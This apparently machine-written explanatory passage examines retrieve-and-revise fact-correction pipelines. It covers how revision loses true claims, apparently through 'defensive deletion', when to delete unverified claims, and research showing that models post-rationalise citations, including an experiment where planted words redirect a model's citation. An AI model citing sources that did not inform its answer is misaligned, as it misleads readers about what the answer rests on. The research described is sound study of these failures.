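The annotators judged the remaining 2% to 3% of claims invalid, for example because the claim wasn't really in the answer. Results varied widely between answers, and there were only 30 answers, so the margin of error is about 13 percentage points for the share of correct claims fully preserved and 14 for the share of wrong claims corrected.

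These rates mean that FactCorrector fixes about 1.6 wrong claims and loses about 1.2 correct ones in an average answer. Before revision, 4.4 of the 6.7 claims are correct, a precision of 66%. If the lost claims disappear, the revised answer has about 4.2 correct claims and 0.6 wrong ones, excluding those only partly preserved. Precision rises to 87%, but the answer has slightly fewer correct claims than before. If the lost claims become false instead, precision is only 70%. The study doesn't separate omissions from distortions or count correct facts that the revision added.

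Removing irrelevant material doesn't explain the losses. The annotators rated only 3% of the correct claims as irrelevant and 8% as partly relevant, but 28% were lost in revision.

An attribution score can hide such losses because a deleted claim no longer counts. In an extreme case, Gao and colleagues tested revision on news summaries, where searches often found the wrong person. EFEC and LaMDA's research step rewrote summaries to be about a different topic, yet EFEC's automatic attribution score rose from 17.9 to 34.6 and LaMDA's from 10.3 to 28.8. RARR changed the summaries little, and its score fell slightly.

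A preservation score detects a change of subject, but it would not have detected the MeTV error, because that edit kept the draft's intent and changed four characters. Huang recommends measuring corrections and regressions separately. For a retrieve-and-revise pipeline, this means sampling drafts and counting how many false claims the revision fixed and how many true claims it lost.

### If the search finds nothing

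When a search finds no evidence for or against a claim, RARR tends to keep the claim, while SERC and FactCorrector try to delete it.

Keeping unsupported claims leaves hallucinations next to properly sourced sentences. But a claim can be legitimate even if no search could ever support it. Gao and colleagues contrast "Frozen is a scary movie", which many people would dispute, with "I got scared watching Frozen", for which the speaker is the only possible source. They consider it subjective and difficult to decide which claims need a source.

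Revision can delete more true claims than false ones. Kim and colleagues used 20 biographies to test a version of SERC that searches separately for each claim. With the 8-billion-parameter model, precision rose from 0.66 to 0.70, but multiplying precision by the number of claims shows that supported claims fell from about 15.5 to 10.2 per biography, while unsupported ones fell from 8.1 to 4.4. The researchers suspect that "defensive deletion" caused the loss. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the same procedure nearly doubled supported claims, from about 10.7 to 20.1, so the loss depends heavily on the model that does the checking and rewriting.

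Which policy is better depends on how often the unverified claims are false and how much harm a false claim does. If *p* is the probability that a claim without evidence is false, deleting it is better when

*p* × harm of a false claim > (1 − *p*) × value of a true claim

If 40% of such claims are false, deleting them is worthwhile when a false claim does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a true one does good. A drug dose easily meets that threshold, but a detail in a travel guide may not. A developer can estimate the percentage that are false by checking a sample by hand.

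A pipeline can also keep a claim and mark it as unverified, or remove only the doubtful part. Huang notes that if the evidence supports the place of an event but not its date, an answer that gives only the place is more useful than a refusal. Huang also describes conformal factuality, which scores the uncertainty of each claim and deletes claims whose score is above a threshold. The developer uses examples with known answers to set the threshold for a chosen level of reliability. That level is guaranteed on average over similar questions, not for each answer, and a system can reach it by giving very little information.

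### Sources found after the answer

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also influenced what the model wrote. If a model remembers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a page that confirms it, the citation is correct but not faithful. The paper calls this post-rationalisation and considers citations added in a separate later step unfaithful "by design".

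RARR's attribution reports don't distinguish evidence that changed the text from evidence that only confirms it. In the draft about India's pay commission, RARR changed the year from 2016 to 2015 because of a snippet, so citing that snippet for the year is faithful. The name of the commission's head came from PaLM's memory, and the same snippet only confirms it.

Having the model cite while it writes doesn't guarantee faithful citations either. In tests by Wallat and colleagues, up to 57% of such citations were post-rationalised. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model answered each question from five passages and cited one for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words from its answer into a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence, and asked again. In one case, the model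 named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better overall, though the experiment was only large enough to detect a difference of about 7 points.

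Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the original study lacked. In one version of the test, they planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. Between 79% and 90% of the new answers cited that passage, but so did all of the original answers, so the high rate doesn't show that the planted words drew the citation. Their other results show how easily similar wording attracts a citation, but not that one in seven ordinary citations is wrong, since the model's original citation for Heath Ledger was correct.

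Whether the system found a source before or after writing the answer matters to a reader who wants to know what the answer is based on, but not to one who only wants to know whether a statement is true, as long as the source is reliable and supports the statement. For example, a doctor might receive a treatment recommendation with a clinical guideline attached. If the model wrote the recommendation from memory, it may have ignored exceptions in the guideline, and the recommendation may not change when the guideline does. Wallat and colleagues single out medicine and law because documents in those fields are complex and a simple check for support can miss such details.

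A search for sources that support a finished conclusion can also be one-sided. A lawyer who sees five cases cited in support of an argument shouldn't assume that the model also checked for cases against it.
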